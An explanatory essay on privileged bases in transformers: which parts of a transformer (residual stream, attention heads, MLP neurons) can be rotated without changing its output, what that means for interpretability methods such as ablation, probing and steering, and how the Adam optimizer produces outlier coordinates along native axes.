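# Privileged bases and axis-aligned assumptions in interpretability and alignment methods

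## What a basis is and what it means for an axis to carry meaning

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, to the next layer. For each word or word fragment, this list may hold a few hundred numbers in a small language model and tens of thousands in a large one. The list is a point in a space with one axis per number, and the set of axes is the basis. The same point has different coordinates in a different basis, just as a street corner has different coordinates on a north–south grid and on a grid that follows a river. The native axes are those of the basis in which the network stores its activations.

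Interpretability research, the attempt to work out what a network's internal numbers stand for, often starts from the native axes because they are easy to access. A researcher can plot, switch off or overwrite coordinate 512, for example, but that doesn't mean it is a sensible thing to study. Researchers call a basis privileged when its axes differ systematically from randomly chosen directions, but they have used the word for several properties that need not occur together.

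### One concept, two sets of axes

Suppose a network stores two features, which are properties of the input that it represents and uses. One is how formal a text is (s), and the other is how positive its tone is (t). If the stored vector is h = (s, t), formality lies along the first axis. Plotting the first coordinate then shows formality, and setting it to zero removes formality without changing tone.

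Now turn the vector by 45 degrees. A rotation is a change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles, and an orthogonal matrix R carries it out. The stored vector becomes

h′ = Rh = ((s − t)/√2, (s + t)/√2).

Both coordinates vary with formality, but neither is enough to determine it. For example, the first coordinate is 0 both for a text that is formal and positive (s = t = 1) and for a text that is neither. If the two features are independent and have equal variance, each coordinate has a correlation of about 0.71 with formality. The rotation loses no information, however. A direction is any unit vector, whether or not it lies along a native axis, and the direction u = (1/√2, 1/√2) recovers formality exactly, since u·h′ = s.

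The dilution gets worse with more dimensions. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of roughly 1/√d of its length along each axis, so in 1,024 dimensions a feature along such a direction contributes about 3 percent of its magnitude to any one coordinate.

Someone who looked only at the coordinates of h′ would call them polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated features. Polysemanticity is an observation that can have more than one cause. The best-known is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but the rotated vector above holds only two features in two dimensions. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how ordinary training might produce such a case. To multiply two inputs x and y, a small network can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 and approximate the two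 squares. Its units then respond to x + y and x − y, at 45 degrees to the inputs, and a researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find that every unit responds to both. One could equally argue that x + y and x − y are the natural features and that the researcher tested for the wrong ones. A reader of the essay gave the physical example of a direction that tracks entropy. It would look polysemantic to someone who knew little thermodynamics, because entropy rises both when a system warms and when two separate gases mix.

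### Local and distributed codes

The question of whether a single unit carries meaning is older than modern language models. In a local code, each unit stands for one thing, while in a distributed code, each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the collection that made the case for distributed codes in psychology, included a chapter by Paul Smolensky on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models. Two years later, Smolensky's *Proper treatment of connectionism* located the meaning of a network's numerical variables below the level of conscious concepts. Smolensky also pointed out that no one specifies what value a hidden unit, one that is neither input nor output, should take. Only the inputs and desired outputs are fixed, so training can divide the computation among the hidden units in any way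 that produces those outputs.

Neuroscientists have had much the same argument about brains. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cat's primary visual cortex that respond to edges of one orientation. But many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques, further from the senses, respond to several task variables at once. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) treats this property as the biological counterpart of polysemanticity. The review *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* (2020) states without qualification that representations in the brain are patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that the responses of single neurons can reveal which algorithm the brain is running if biological constraints both narrow the range of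 possible algorithms and shape what individual neurons respond to.

Likewise, the units of an artificial network are worth reading one by one only if something ties the computation to individual units. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, whether this holds varies from one part to another.

### Where the vectors sit in a transformer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most later work follows. The model turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a vector, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Each layer has an attention block and then an MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). A block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and it "writes" by adding a vector to it. At the end, one more matrix converts the stream into scores for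 the next token. Attention heads, several to a layer and working in parallel, carry information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP block handles each token separately:

x ← x + W_out σ(W_in x)

Here x is the residual stream vector and σ is the activation function, a simple nonlinear operation applied to each number separately. The simplest activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

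An MLP neuron is one entry of σ(W_in x), and a residual coordinate is one entry of the residual stream vector x. The activation function acts on each MLP neuron separately, but apart from a normalisation step, the layers reach residual coordinates only through matrices, which can mix them freely. Elhage and colleagues therefore concluded that the residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate it and every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour.

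The literature uses the word "neuron" loosely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves it for the axes of a privileged basis, whereas de Varda and colleagues also use it for residual coordinates. A reader who misses the difference can easily mistake evidence about one kind of axis for evidence about the other.

### Four senses of privilege

The argument about rotating matrices concerns privilege in the architectural sense, in which axes are special if rotating them changes the function that the network computes. MLP neurons meet this condition, as a small example with ReLU shows. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The order of the two operations matters, so no adjustment of the surrounding matrices can compensate for the rotation. *A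 Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical lemma that the only invertible linear maps that commute with ReLU are those that reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors.

Other researchers use a statistical definition, in which a basis is privileged if activations have a different distribution along its axes than along random directions. They usually measure this with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and rises when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

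The remaining two senses, which de Varda and colleagues distinguish, concern what an axis responds to. Privilege in the semantic sense means that an axis tracks some concept, such as sentiment or grammatical number, better than a random direction does. It is always relative to a supplied list of concepts, as the multiplication example showed. Privilege in the convergent sense means that the same axis appears in independently trained networks, so testing for it requires a second network but no list of concepts.

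It is tempting to suppose that architectural privilege brings the others with it. An untrained MLP is enough to refute this. Give it random Gaussian weights and look at the values of W_in x, just before the activation function. The axes there are architecturally special, for the reason just given. But a rotated Gaussian matrix is only another Gaussian matrix, so the values have no distinctive distribution along the axes, and no axis has an advantage over a random direction in tracking a concept. A second network with different random weights will share no axes with the first beyond chance. (Just after a ReLU the axes do bear a statistical mark, because no coordinate is ever negative. That comes from the clipping, and it implies nothing about concepts.)

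Training can align features with a network's axes, but it does not have to. Elhage and colleagues describe a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, not a guarantee that features will line up with the axes. The activation function may encourage alignment, but cleanly interpretable neurons seemed rare in the large language models they had studied. How rare they are is now disputed. For vision models, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons looked no more interpretable than random linear combinations of neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks whose adjacent layers match up to a linear map must also agree on their single-unit axes, provided that the networks are sufficiently minimal and the task is sufficiently hard. The theorem therefore does not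 cover a wide network with more neurons than it needs.

A basis can have other kinds of privilege even when the architecture does not privilege it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured residual coordinates in a transformer with 200 million parameters and found kurtosis far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails persisted in a model whose normalisation step they had altered so that the whole stream could rotate with practically no change in loss. A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because the features themselves could have Gaussian values. On semantic and convergent privilege, de Varda and colleagues found that residual coordinates in 12 language models matched other models, and a set of linguistic features, slightly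 but consistently better than randomly rotated axes did, though much less well than the best rotation found.

A polysemantic axis can still carry meaning, although many people take polysemanticity as proof that it doesn't. The relevant comparison is with a random direction, which in 1,024 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the direction of any given feature. An axis with a cosine of 0.3 to each of five unrelated features would be polysemantic and useless as a clean readout of any of them, but its cosine with each would still be about ten times that of a typical random direction.

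Researchers are still giving the word "privileged" new meanings. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) studies networks whose training requires the first coordinate to be useful alone, then the first two together, and so on. This objective puts the axes in order, and the paper reserves its version of the term for axes that are both identifiable and aligned with the objective. Calling a basis "privileged" is therefore rather uninformative unless the author specifies the test used.

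### Which methods depend on the axes

A method is axis-dependent if rotating the activations changes its result by more than the same rotation. If the result only rotates with the activations, the method is rotation-equivariant, and the choice of axes makes no difference.

Single-unit ablation, which sets one coordinate to zero and measures the effect, depends on the choice of axes. In the formality example, deleting the first coordinate of h removes formality and nothing else. Deleting the first coordinate of h′ leaves a vector whose readout along u is (s + t)/2, which is half the old formality signal plus half the tone signal. Top-k selection, which keeps the k largest coordinates and discards the rest, also depends on the axes. With k = 1, it keeps all of the vector (3, 0), but if a 45-degree rotation turns that vector into (2.12, 2.12), it keeps only half the squared length. Ablation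 always deletes something and top-k selection always returns k coordinates, so neither method reveals when the axes are arbitrary.

Rotating the basis does not change the effect of difference-of-means steering. The researcher averages the activations over each of two sets of inputs, subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v, and adds a multiple αv to an activation h to push the model's behaviour one way. If every activation rotates by R, the difference becomes Rv, and adding αRv to Rh gives R(h + αv), the same edit in new coordinates. Elhage and colleagues mention a gender direction of this type, the difference between the word vectors for "man" and "woman".

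Linear probes can belong to either group. A probe is a weight vector w fitted so that w·h predicts a label. Since (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, every probe in the old basis has a counterpart in the new one with identical predictions, and an unregularised fit is rotation-equivariant. A penalty on the squared length of w preserves this, because rotation keeps lengths. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights breaks it, because the penalty is 1 for the weight vector (1, 0) but 1.41 for its rotated counterpart (0.71, 0.71). Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before the fit, a routine step that few people think of as an assumption, also ties the probe to the axes. de Varda and colleagues rescale in this way and then measure how unevenly the weights are spread across coordinates, but they repeat the measurement on randomly rotated activations to see what the native axes contribute.

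Measures for comparing two networks show the same division. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that the popular ones, including centered kernel alignment, canonical correlation analysis and Procrustes distance, are unaffected by rotation. Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, where X and Y hold the two networks' responses to the same inputs. Their stricter alternative allows Q only to reorder the units, and a "soft" version extends it to networks of different sizes. Using it, they found that the responses of individual units recur across networks more than expected by chance, even in deep layers. Procrustes distance could not have detected this, because it is zero between a network's activations and a rotated copy of them.

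## Which parts of a transformer can be rotated without changing its output

If we rotate a trained transformer's residual stream and adjust the weight matrices on either side to compensate, we get a second model that has different residual coordinates but gives the same output for every input. A claim such as "coordinate 512 tracks formality" may be true of the first model and false of the second, so it can't be a claim about the function they both compute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalizes this. If a measurement can be altered by changing the weights in a way that preserves every output, it describes the choice of weights rather than the function. Different parts of a transformer allow different output-preserving changes.

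### The residual stream

Leave normalisation aside for a moment. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, which supplies the starting vector for each token, and let W_U be the unembedding, which converts the final stream into token scores. To write the stream in a new basis, choose a rotation R and replace four kinds of matrix:

W_E → R W_E  W_in → W_in Rᵀ  W_out → R W_out  W_U → W_U Rᵀ

The stream now starts at Rx instead of x. The first block multiplies it by the new input matrix and gets W_in Rᵀ R x = W_in x, because RᵀR is the identity. Every value inside the block, before and after the nonlinearity, is therefore unchanged. The block then adds R W_out σ(W_in x) to Rx, which gives R(x + W_out σ(W_in x)), the rotated version of the old stream. The same happens in every later block, and W_U Rᵀ cancels the rotation at the end. Attention blocks work the same way, with the query, key and value matrices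 in the role of W_in. Biases and position vectors that the model adds to the stream must also be rotated, but biases inside a block stay as they are.

So far, any invertible matrix would work in place of R, with its inverse in place of Rᵀ. Normalisation narrows the choice to rotations. RMSNorm, a common form, divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its length. A rotation preserves length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. Stretching an axis can change the length, so the order matters. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), but doubling the first coordinate, normalising, and then halving that coordinate gives (0.42, 0.55).

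*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved the result for a whole RMSNorm network and called it computational invariance. The result also holds up under the rounding errors of real hardware. When Elhage and colleagues rotated the model whose normalisation step they had altered, its loss changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

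All layers must share the same rotation R, because the skip connection adds each block's output to the residual stream, and the sum is only meaningful if both are in the same basis. *ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry as a single coupled rotation of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this constraint when they used the invariance to shrink models. They wanted to rotate the stream onto its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and delete the coordinates with the least variance. The principal components differed between blocks, so they gave each block its own rotation and inserted an extra matrix into the skip connection to convert between bases. Slicing Llama-2 70B by 25 percent raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.32 to 4.60. They had also tried deleting the rows or columns with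 the smallest norms, and perplexity rose into the thousands after they deleted only a few. The two attempts used different selection rules as well as different bases, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from cutting along native axes.

### Normalisation gains and the unembedding

Many transformers instead use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Both the mean subtraction and the gains depend on the basis.

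Subtracting the mean turns (3, 1, 1, 1) into (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). This removes the component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is why LayerNorm does not commute with every rotation, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But the all-ones direction has the same component along every native axis, so it singles out none of them. Any rotation that leaves this direction in place still commutes with the subtraction. In a stream with 1,024 coordinates, these are all the rotations of the 1,023-dimensional space perpendicular to that direction.

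Each gain scales one coordinate, so rotating a vector before applying the gains and rotating it back afterward can change the result. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). If one first rotates (1, 1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, 1.41), the gains leave that unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, 1). However, a matrix always follows the gains, and a matrix times a diagonal matrix of gains is just another matrix, so one can fold the gains into the weights before rotating and then ignore them.

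Ashkboos and colleagues convert a LayerNorm model in this way before rotating it. They multiply each W_in by the gains of the LayerNorm before it, and the unembedding by the gains of the last one. They build the mean subtraction into the embedding and every W_out, so the stream always has mean zero. This leaves RMSNorm without gains between the blocks and doesn't change the model's outputs. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models to make them easier to store at low precision, also begins by folding the gains into the weights.

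Without this step, rotating a model in its original form will generally change its output. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured how well a separate scale and offset for each coordinate could absorb a rotation in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. One test rotation turned each pair of coordinates (a, b) into (−b, a), which only swaps them and flips a sign. Under LayerNorm, this rotation left a relative error of 0.05, compared with 0.34 for a dense rotation that mixed all the coordinates. Under RMSNorm, the errors were 0.002 and 0.33. The error for the swap is higher under LayerNorm because flipping a sign changes the mean of the coordinates. The dense rotation leaves a large error under both because scaling and shifting each coordinate separately cannot mix them. The same function can still be computed in the rotated basis if a full matrix replaces the separate scales.

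Some models tie the unembedding to the embedding, so that W_U = W_Eᵀ. Rotating the whole residual stream preserves the tie, since W_U Rᵀ = W_Eᵀ Rᵀ = (R W_E)ᵀ. Folding the final normalization gains into the unembedding alone breaks it, so the converted model has to store two separate matrices.

If the unembedding W_U is frozen, R must leave every token's vector unchanged. The vectors of 50,000 tokens will normally span a stream of 768 dimensions, so only the identity qualifies. Oskin describes the unembedding as supplying "a privileged set of directions in an otherwise arbitrary space". These token directions need not lie near a native axis, so they are no reason to read single coordinates. They also don't determine where a network represents everything else. After aligning two models from different seeds by their unembeddings, Oskin found that they represented the same concepts in frames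 about 90 degrees apart, as one would expect of unrelated directions.

### Inside an attention head

An attention head computes a query q = W_Q x for one token and a key k = W_K x for another, and the score between the tokens depends only on the product q·k. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by the inverse of its transpose therefore leaves the score unchanged. This allows many more transformations than rotation, because no operation between W_Q and W_K depends on the lengths of the queries or keys.

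For example, the query q = (1, 2) and the key k = (3, 1) have a score of 5. If we multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every key by 10, the query becomes (10, 2), the key becomes (0.3, 1), and the score is still 5. But the cosine similarity between the key (3, 1) and another key (1, 3) changes from 0.6 to 0.97. The lengths of keys and the angles between them can therefore change without affecting what the head computes.

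Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs. They dispute only that key geometry can explain why KeyDiff works in practice. As a replacement, they propose the average of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)² over the queries that actually occur. This measures how much the scores would change if one key were swapped for the other, and it is the same for every choice of Λ.

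Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which restrict the choice of Λ. RoPE splits a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair in the query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. This puts a position-dependent rotation between W_Q and W_K, and Λ cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that Λ can then only rotate and scale each pair as a unit. For a head of width 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in Λ from 4,096 to 64. The older sinusoidal encodings don't restrict Λ, because the model only adds them to its input.

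RoPE thus makes pairs of coordinates special, since each pair rotates at its own speed, but the two axes within a pair remain arbitrary. Cosine similarity is just as unreliable as before, because scaling each pair by its own factor can still change it from 0.6 to 0.97 if the two coordinates in the example belong to different pairs. Methods that exploit the symmetry need to account for RoPE's restriction on rotations. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) corrects an optimizer for rotations inside heads. On a small test task, it reached a final accuracy of 0.977 when it allowed only for the rotations that RoPE permits, against 0.955 when it assumed general ones.

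The value vectors, which carry the content that a head moves between tokens, can be transformed by any invertible matrix S, even under RoPE. The head takes a weighted average of these vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix. Applying S to every value vector also applies S to their average, and folding S⁻¹ into the output matrix cancels it. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that query heads that share one set of keys and values must also share the transformation.

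### MLP neurons

The nonlinearity in an MLP block acts on each number separately, so the rotation argument does not apply there. In the earlier example, a 45-degree rotation carried (1, −1) to (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so undoing the rotation gives (1, −1) again. Without the rotation, ReLU gives (1, 0).

No other matrix after the ReLU can repair the mismatch for every input. The rotation takes a second input, (0, −1), to (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU turns (0, −1) into (0, 0). The repairing matrix would have to send (0.71, 0) to (0, 0) and its double, (1.41, 0), to (1, 0), which is impossible because a matrix that sends a vector to zero also sends its double to zero.

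The general rule that only reordering and positive rescaling pass through ReLU has a short proof. Suppose that applying an invertible matrix A before the ReLU is equivalent to applying a matrix B after it, so that ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x.

1. Let x be −1 on axis j and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is zero, so column j of A cannot contain a negative entry.
2. Let x be 1 on axis i, −1 on axis j and 0 elsewhere. ReLU removes the −1, so the right-hand side is what it would be for axis i alone, which is column i of A.
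3. In each row, then, the positive part of (entry i minus entry j) equals entry i. As neither entry is negative, one of them must be zero.

Each row of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out the corresponding matrices for other activation functions and found that these matrices also only reorder and rescale the coordinates. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, doesn't allow even rescaling, because doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.84 to 1.95.

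Some MLP blocks are gated, meaning they multiply the output of the nonlinearity, element by element, by a second linear function of the residual stream. Multiplying a neuron's linear factor by any nonzero number, including a negative one, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the block's output unchanged. The sign of the neuron's activation is therefore arbitrary, although rescaling doesn't change which inputs produce its largest activations in absolute value.

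One can rotate the neurons after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in the next matrix. But *GaugeQuant* points out that the weights cannot fully absorb the first step. The model would have to perform the rotation as an extra operation each time it runs, which changes the computation rather than just describing it differently.

### Whether different networks arrive at the same neurons

The symmetry argument concerns two sets of weights that compute the same function, so it does not settle whether two networks that start from different random weights will end up with the same neurons. *Contravariance Theory*, by Daniel Yamins and Aran Nayebi, gives conditions under which they must. It rests on the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

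Their first theorem assumes that two networks match at two adjacent layers up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. A ReLU neuron puts a crease in the next layer's input along the boundary where the neuron switches on. An affine map that loses no information can't create or remove a crease. Every crease in one network must therefore coincide with a crease in the other, and two neurons that switch on along the same boundary have inputs that are multiples of each other.

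This works only for neurons that the task uses, meaning that some inputs fall on each side of the boundary and the next layer gives the neuron a nonzero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used neurons with which the layer can reach a given loss. At least a fraction m/d of the layer's d neurons must then have a match in the other network. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the theorem guarantees matches for at least 60 percent if the task needs 600 neurons, but only 5 percent if it needs 50.

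A second theorem drops the assumption about adjacent layers. If two networks match at their last layer, the match spreads backwards one layer at a time, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". This theorem needs stronger premises, namely that each layer is minimal, meaning no neuron could be deleted or merged into another, and that the weights avoid certain exceptional values. Those values have zero volume in the space of all weights, but trained weights aren't drawn uniformly at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptional values.

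Minimality is the premise I would expect to fail first in a large language model.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that layers probably use much of their width, because larger models keep reaching lower losses. This shows that extra capacity helps overall, but not that the task requires most of the neurons in any given layer, and they have not measured m for a real network. The theorems cover only ReLU and softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, although Yamins and Nayebi expect them to extend to GELU. A neuron that recurs in every network could still be polysemantic in all of them.

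Some evidence for the mechanism comes from vision networks. Thobani and colleagues, whose results Yamins and Nayebi reproduce, compared image classifiers trained from different seeds. Linear maps between the networks fitted well just before each nonlinearity and much less well just after it. The fit should have been equally good in both places if the nonlinearities made no real difference to the task.

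For transformers, the theory predicts that used MLP neurons match one to one, and that attention heads match as wholes, up to the changes of internal coordinates described above. It makes no such prediction for residual coordinates, and Proposition 11 of the paper shows why. If a network A has residual stream x, changing the neighbouring matrices can produce a network B with stream Rx, which matches x perfectly up to a linear map. If no coordinate of A is a linear combination of the others, coordinate i of B can be a multiple of coordinate j of A on every input only if row i of R lies along axis j. A typical dense matrix has no such row, so no coordinates match. The proposition allows R to be any invertible matrix, which ignores normalisation, but the proof also works for a typical rotation.

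Yamins and Nayebi use this proposition to reinterpret a negative result from Kapoor and colleagues, who had looked for matching axes in vision transformers. They argue that tests on residual coordinates would miss axes that exist in the MLP layers. However, the proposition shows only that residual coordinates can be rotated without changing the transformer's output, and training may still favour some bases. Such a training effect is needed to explain the slight matches that de Varda and colleagues found between residual coordinates across language models. The main suspected cause is the Adam optimizer, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

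### What each symmetry licenses

One can object that training produces a single set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about the model people actually use, even if other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that the fact concerns those weights and the training that produced them, so a researcher should show that it recurs across seeds and training runs before drawing a more general conclusion. The table applies this distinction between function and weights to each space. Its last column lists what depends on the function alone, and anything beyond that needs evidence from trained models.

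| Space | Changes that preserve the output | What one can attribute to the function |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | One rotation, shared by all layers | Angles between directions, and subspaces, but not single coordinates |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains folded in | Rotations that fix the all-ones direction; all rotations after conversion to RMSNorm | The same, once the mean is removed |
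| Residual stream with a frozen unembedding | Normally none | Positions relative to the token directions; native axes gain no meaning from this |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix on the queries, with its inverse transpose on the keys | Attention scores, but not the lengths of keys or the angles between them |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Rotation and scaling within each coordinate pair | Attention scores and the role of each pair, but not cosines between whole keys |
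| Values and head outputs | Any invertible matrix, with its inverse in the output matrix | The combined value–output map, but not single value coordinates |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | Which inputs activate a neuron, but not its index or the size of its activation |
| MLP neurons with GELU | Reordering | A neuron's full response, but not its index |
| MLP neurons with a gate | Reordering, and nonzero rescaling of the ungated factor | A neuron's response up to scale and sign |

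## How the Adam optimizer makes residual coordinates unequal

Rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so in theory no residual coordinate is special. Yet trained language models usually have a few outlier coordinates with values many times larger than the rest. Tim Dettmers reported values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues (2023) were puzzled that these large features lay along native axes, though their size alone was not surprising. A feature in a random direction would be spread thinly over all the coordinates. If the architecture doesn't favour the native axes, something in training must favour them.

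### The kurtosis test

To detect a privileged basis without choosing a cutoff for "large", Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis. They took the coordinates x_i of one token's residual vector as a sample with mean μ and computed

kurtosis = average of (x_i − μ)⁴ / [average of (x_i − μ)²]²

and then averaged the result over many tokens. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a few large values. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and one more has the value 30, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 220.

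Random directions give a kurtosis of 3, the value for any Gaussian distribution. One can generate a random direction in d dimensions by drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the list to length 1, so the coordinates of a feature along such a direction look like Gaussian samples. A token's vector is a sum of many features, each multiplied by its strength, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian.

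A privileged basis can still score 3. If a network gave each of 1,280 concepts its own coordinate, and each concept's strength followed a Gaussian distribution, every coordinate would be perfectly interpretable and the kurtosis would be 3. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely because they expected many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and sparse features aligned with the coordinates would produce heavy tails. The test also cannot show how many coordinates are special. In the numerical example, a single coordinate produces the score of 220, and rotating the other 1,279 among themselves would not change it much.

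### Ruling out normalisation and rounding errors

Elhage and colleagues counted any value beyond ±6 in their 200-million-parameter model as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates had outliers.

The basis-dependent parts of LayerNorm, which were the first suspected cause of the outliers, are not needed to produce them. A model whose normalisation had no mean subtraction and only one gain for the whole vector performed as well as the original, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.

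Rounding error was another possible explanation. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses detail, and a network might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which ruled out any such benefit when the model runs. Rounding could still have mattered during training, when the computer also stores gradients of very different sizes.

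To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one, all layers shared a single rotation, so they worked in the same basis as each other but a different basis from the stream. In the other, every read from the stream and every write to it had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same basis. Both models matched the baseline's loss, which is evidence against the idea that numerical precision makes the native axes useful.

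In both models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. With the shared rotation, tails about as heavy as the baseline's reappeared in the basis in which the layers computed. With independent rotations, only slightly heavy tails remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers appeared in the basis of the weights rather than the basis of the stream, and they became large only when all the layers shared a basis.

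This suggested that the cause was Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training, because Adam rescales the update to each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues considered this explanation provisional because they had reached it by elimination, had not trained a model with a different optimizer, and could not rule out an unidentified mechanism.

### How Adam's step depends on the axes

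Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient g, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to

m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction, m equals g and √v equals the absolute value of g. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by practically the same amount, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

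If two weights have the gradient (3, 0.1), SGD steps along (3, 0.1) and Adam steps along (1, 1), ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradient's coordinates to (2.05, 2.19). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the original axes this step is (1.41, 0). Adam's two steps are therefore 45 degrees apart, even though the loss and the starting point are the same. SGD steps along (2.05, 2.19) in the rotated axes, which is the same step as (3, 0.1) in the original axes.

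Over many steps, Adam favours small but consistent gradients, but only if they lie along one of the axes it uses. Suppose weight A has a gradient of 0.001 at every step, while weight B's gradient alternates between 1 and −0.9. B's average gradient is 0.05, which is 50 times A's, so SGD moves B 50 times as far. Adam divides each average by the weight's root-mean-square gradient, which is 0.001 for A and about 0.95 for B, so it moves A 19 times as far as B. If Adam uses axes rotated by 45 degrees, B's fluctuations dominate both coordinates, so Adam divides both by nearly the same amount and B again moves 50 times as far as A.

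In a transformer, each row of W_out holds the weights that write to one residual coordinate, so a steady push on one row can make that coordinate grow. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so a row can stay large only if the push from the loss outweighs the decay. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) measured this push in Pythia, a family of open language models. For the largest coordinates, the push from the raw gradient was about 0.0001 relative to the size of the weights, compared with a decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push exceeded the decay for the whole group of large coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. Large coordinates that later collapsed received a similar push to those that lasted, so the push did not predict which would last.

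Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general criterion for which optimizers depend on the axes. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix, and let Q be a rotation that turns it into GQ. An optimizer that uses only the current gradient respects all such rotations exactly when its update has the form

H(GGᵀ) G

where H is any matrix computed from GGᵀ. The reason is that (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, so H stays the same and the update simply becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ. SGD satisfies the criterion with H equal to a constant. A nonlinear function applied to each entry of G never satisfies it. Singh also covers optimizers that remember earlier gradients, and places Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor among those that depend on the axes, and SGD with momentum, Shampoo and Muon among those that do not.

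Singh then trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated queries and keys. Under Adam, the two models moved apart at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as a pair that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56 percent. Under gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close as the perturbed pair. These rotations were inside attention heads, but the same algebra applies to the residual stream.

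Adam works the same way if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. It therefore favours the native axes as a group but no particular one, and which coordinates become outliers can depend on chance. McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest coordinates in Pythia-410m were entirely different in each of three runs with different random seeds.

### Training the same model with and without Adam

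By the symmetry argument, if the optimizer is rotation-equivariant, normalisation has no per-coordinate gains, and the starting weights are random Gaussians, then every rotated version of a trained network is as likely to emerge as the original. Training could still produce a very large feature, but it would lie along a native axis only by coincidence.

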